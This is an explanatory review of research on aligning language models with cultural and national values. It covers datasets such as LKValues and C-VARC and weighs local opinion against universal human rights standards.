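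People also want things from an assistant that surveys of values don't cover. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorts people's wishes into familiar values such as honesty and equality, but adds a category for usability. Ordinary preference data has the opposite weakness of mixing values with everything else people want. In PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, Yao and colleagues found that only 11.4% of the written feedback mentioned values as a reason for preferring an answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

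Re3Culture avoids this by asking for the values directly. A language model checked whether each written answer fitted the participant's ranking. It found a conflict in 4.7% of cases, and in 15.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The ranking therefore contains some information, but most answers fitted either order. The main experiments don't test whether training on this data improves a model.

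### Who speaks for a country?

Yao and colleagues asked participants to answer once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. For example, a person may care for an elderly parent out of affection while believing that the neighbours expect it as a duty. Perceived expectations can be outdated or stereotyped. When language models played members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to perceived expectations than to people's own values.

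This is a reason to be cautious about PLURAL's human test, in which evaluators judged what was typical of a country rather than what they themselves wanted. One evaluator praised an answer as "quintessentially Indian", which could describe either a faithful answer or a caricature. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the line between representing a country and stereotyping it is unclear.

The same question applies to national datasets on a smaller scale. Sri Lanka has no official list of values, so *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) chose its values through an online survey of 205 volunteers, conducted in Sinhala, Tamil and English. It kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of respondents endorsed. Like a majority vote on a label, this threshold can drop a value that everyone in a minority holds. Even if the volunteers were a random sample, the margin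 of error near the threshold would be about seven percentage points.

A language model then found these values in Sri Lankan news stories and wrote roughly 150,000 short scenarios, each explaining how a situation supports a value. The team translated the scenarios into Sinhala with Google Translate. Tamil speakers helped choose the values, but there is no Tamil version of the data.

The researchers trained several models on this data and tested them on 1,000 questions about which of two statements is justifiable. The table shows the models' accuracy in English and Sinhala.

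| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 61.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion parameters | 73.4% | 56.9% |

Muthugala and colleagues suspect that Aya needed different training settings, since it did well at writing explanations, which is what it was trained to do. The gains for Qwen overstate what it learned about values, because the smaller Qwen model gave answers in an unusable format 18% of the time before training, and the team had mixed in 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. Google's Gemma 4 scored 95.3% without this training, so the test may depend more on reading Sinhala and sharing common moral judgements than on anything distinctively Sri Lankan.

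### Are a state's official values its people's?

China has an official list of 12 "core socialist values", including patriotism, civility and the rule of law. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides them into 50 narrower values and collects 257,609 rules of thumb to match. Most came from Chinese sources, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. But more than a quarter of the initial rules came from two English-language collections, including Social Chemistry, after a language model had removed those that didn't fit the framework.

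Forty annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with two annotators per rule, and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa above 0.85). But they were instructed to check whether each rule was relevant to the official framework and consistent with it, and to rewrite any rule that conflicted with the framework. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they or anyone else endorsed the framework.

A second check comes closer to popular opinion. Five Chinese people who had not worked on the corpus read 170 scenarios on sensitive subjects such as drugs, surrogacy and politics. For each scenario, they chose between an answer based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a contrasting rule from the English-language collections, and a distractor. Each person chose the C-VARC answer at least 87.5% of the time overall, but on politics the rate ranged from 68% to 96%. Seven language models varied more on politics, from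 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 86% for two Chinese models, so Wu and colleagues treat politics separately.

Five people are too few to represent China, and the test offered them a foreign alternative but no Chinese one, so it can't show how they would choose between an official position and a view that many of their neighbours hold. Wu and colleagues say that the corpus covers only the official framework, not all the values in Chinese society, and a developer should say the same of a model trained on it.

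They also tested the rules as training material, using each one to generate a realistic question for a model to learn from. On a Chinese test of moral judgement, this training raised a Llama model's score by 3.1 points and a Qwen model's by 4.6. Training Llama on questions generated from the names of the values alone lowered its score, leaving it 12.8 points below the Llama model trained with the rules.

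### Local values and universal rights

Fitting a model to local opinion can conflict with rights that are meant to apply everywhere. In the World Values Survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would have to treat the question as open.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether models whose answers are less Western violate human rights principles more often. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Five older models answered the survey's questions, and three language models judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The table shows how closely each model's answers resembled those of Western countries, and how often they violated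 the declaration and the charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

| Model | Resemblance to Western countries | Violates the Universal Declaration | Violates the ASEAN charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2 to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but that holds only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, the most Western model by this measure, and both Qwen and BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 on the ASEAN charter. The judges also counted some factual claims as violations, such as the answer that a country "fairly often" prevents opposition candidates from running. The survey answers are better evidence of a conflict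 than this comparison of models.

Agarwal and colleagues ran into this conflict when they built PLURAL. If a respondent thought that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that defend that view. The researchers leave it to others to decide what to do with these replies. Training on PLURAL hardly changed the models' average error on gender equality, perhaps because the models' earlier safety training limited the effect.

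Defenders of local values object to anyone imposing a single standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that building AI on one moral doctrine would force it on people who reject it. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) goes further and calls large companies' alignment methods colonial, because the companies treat their instructions as universal and give the communities that will live with the model no chance to dispute them or adapt them to local circumstances. Some critics extend the objection to human rights, which they regard as Western ideas that nobody should impose on other societies.

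The case for a universal standard is that human rights have much wider support than any company's rules. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposes them as a baseline that many cultures recognise and communities can add to. Zhou and colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and that the regional charters share its core principles, though the African one gives more weight to collective rights. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect the declaration, adds that the EU's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation and a Council of Europe convention all use international human rights law as the standard for AI.

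This kind of baseline addresses much of Gabriel's concern, since it leaves most questions about family, faith and manners to local judgement. But someone still has to interpret the rights. Two members of Zhou's team disagreed on 12% of a sample of answers, for instance over whether it violates anyone's rights to not want drug addicts as neighbours. If only a company's staff decide such cases, the complaint in *Decolonial AI Alignment* still applies.

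The argument for following local values is weak on violence against wives, though. In Tajikistan, 23% of people said that it is never justified. Their values are as local as the majority's, and a model fitted to the majority's views would contradict them.
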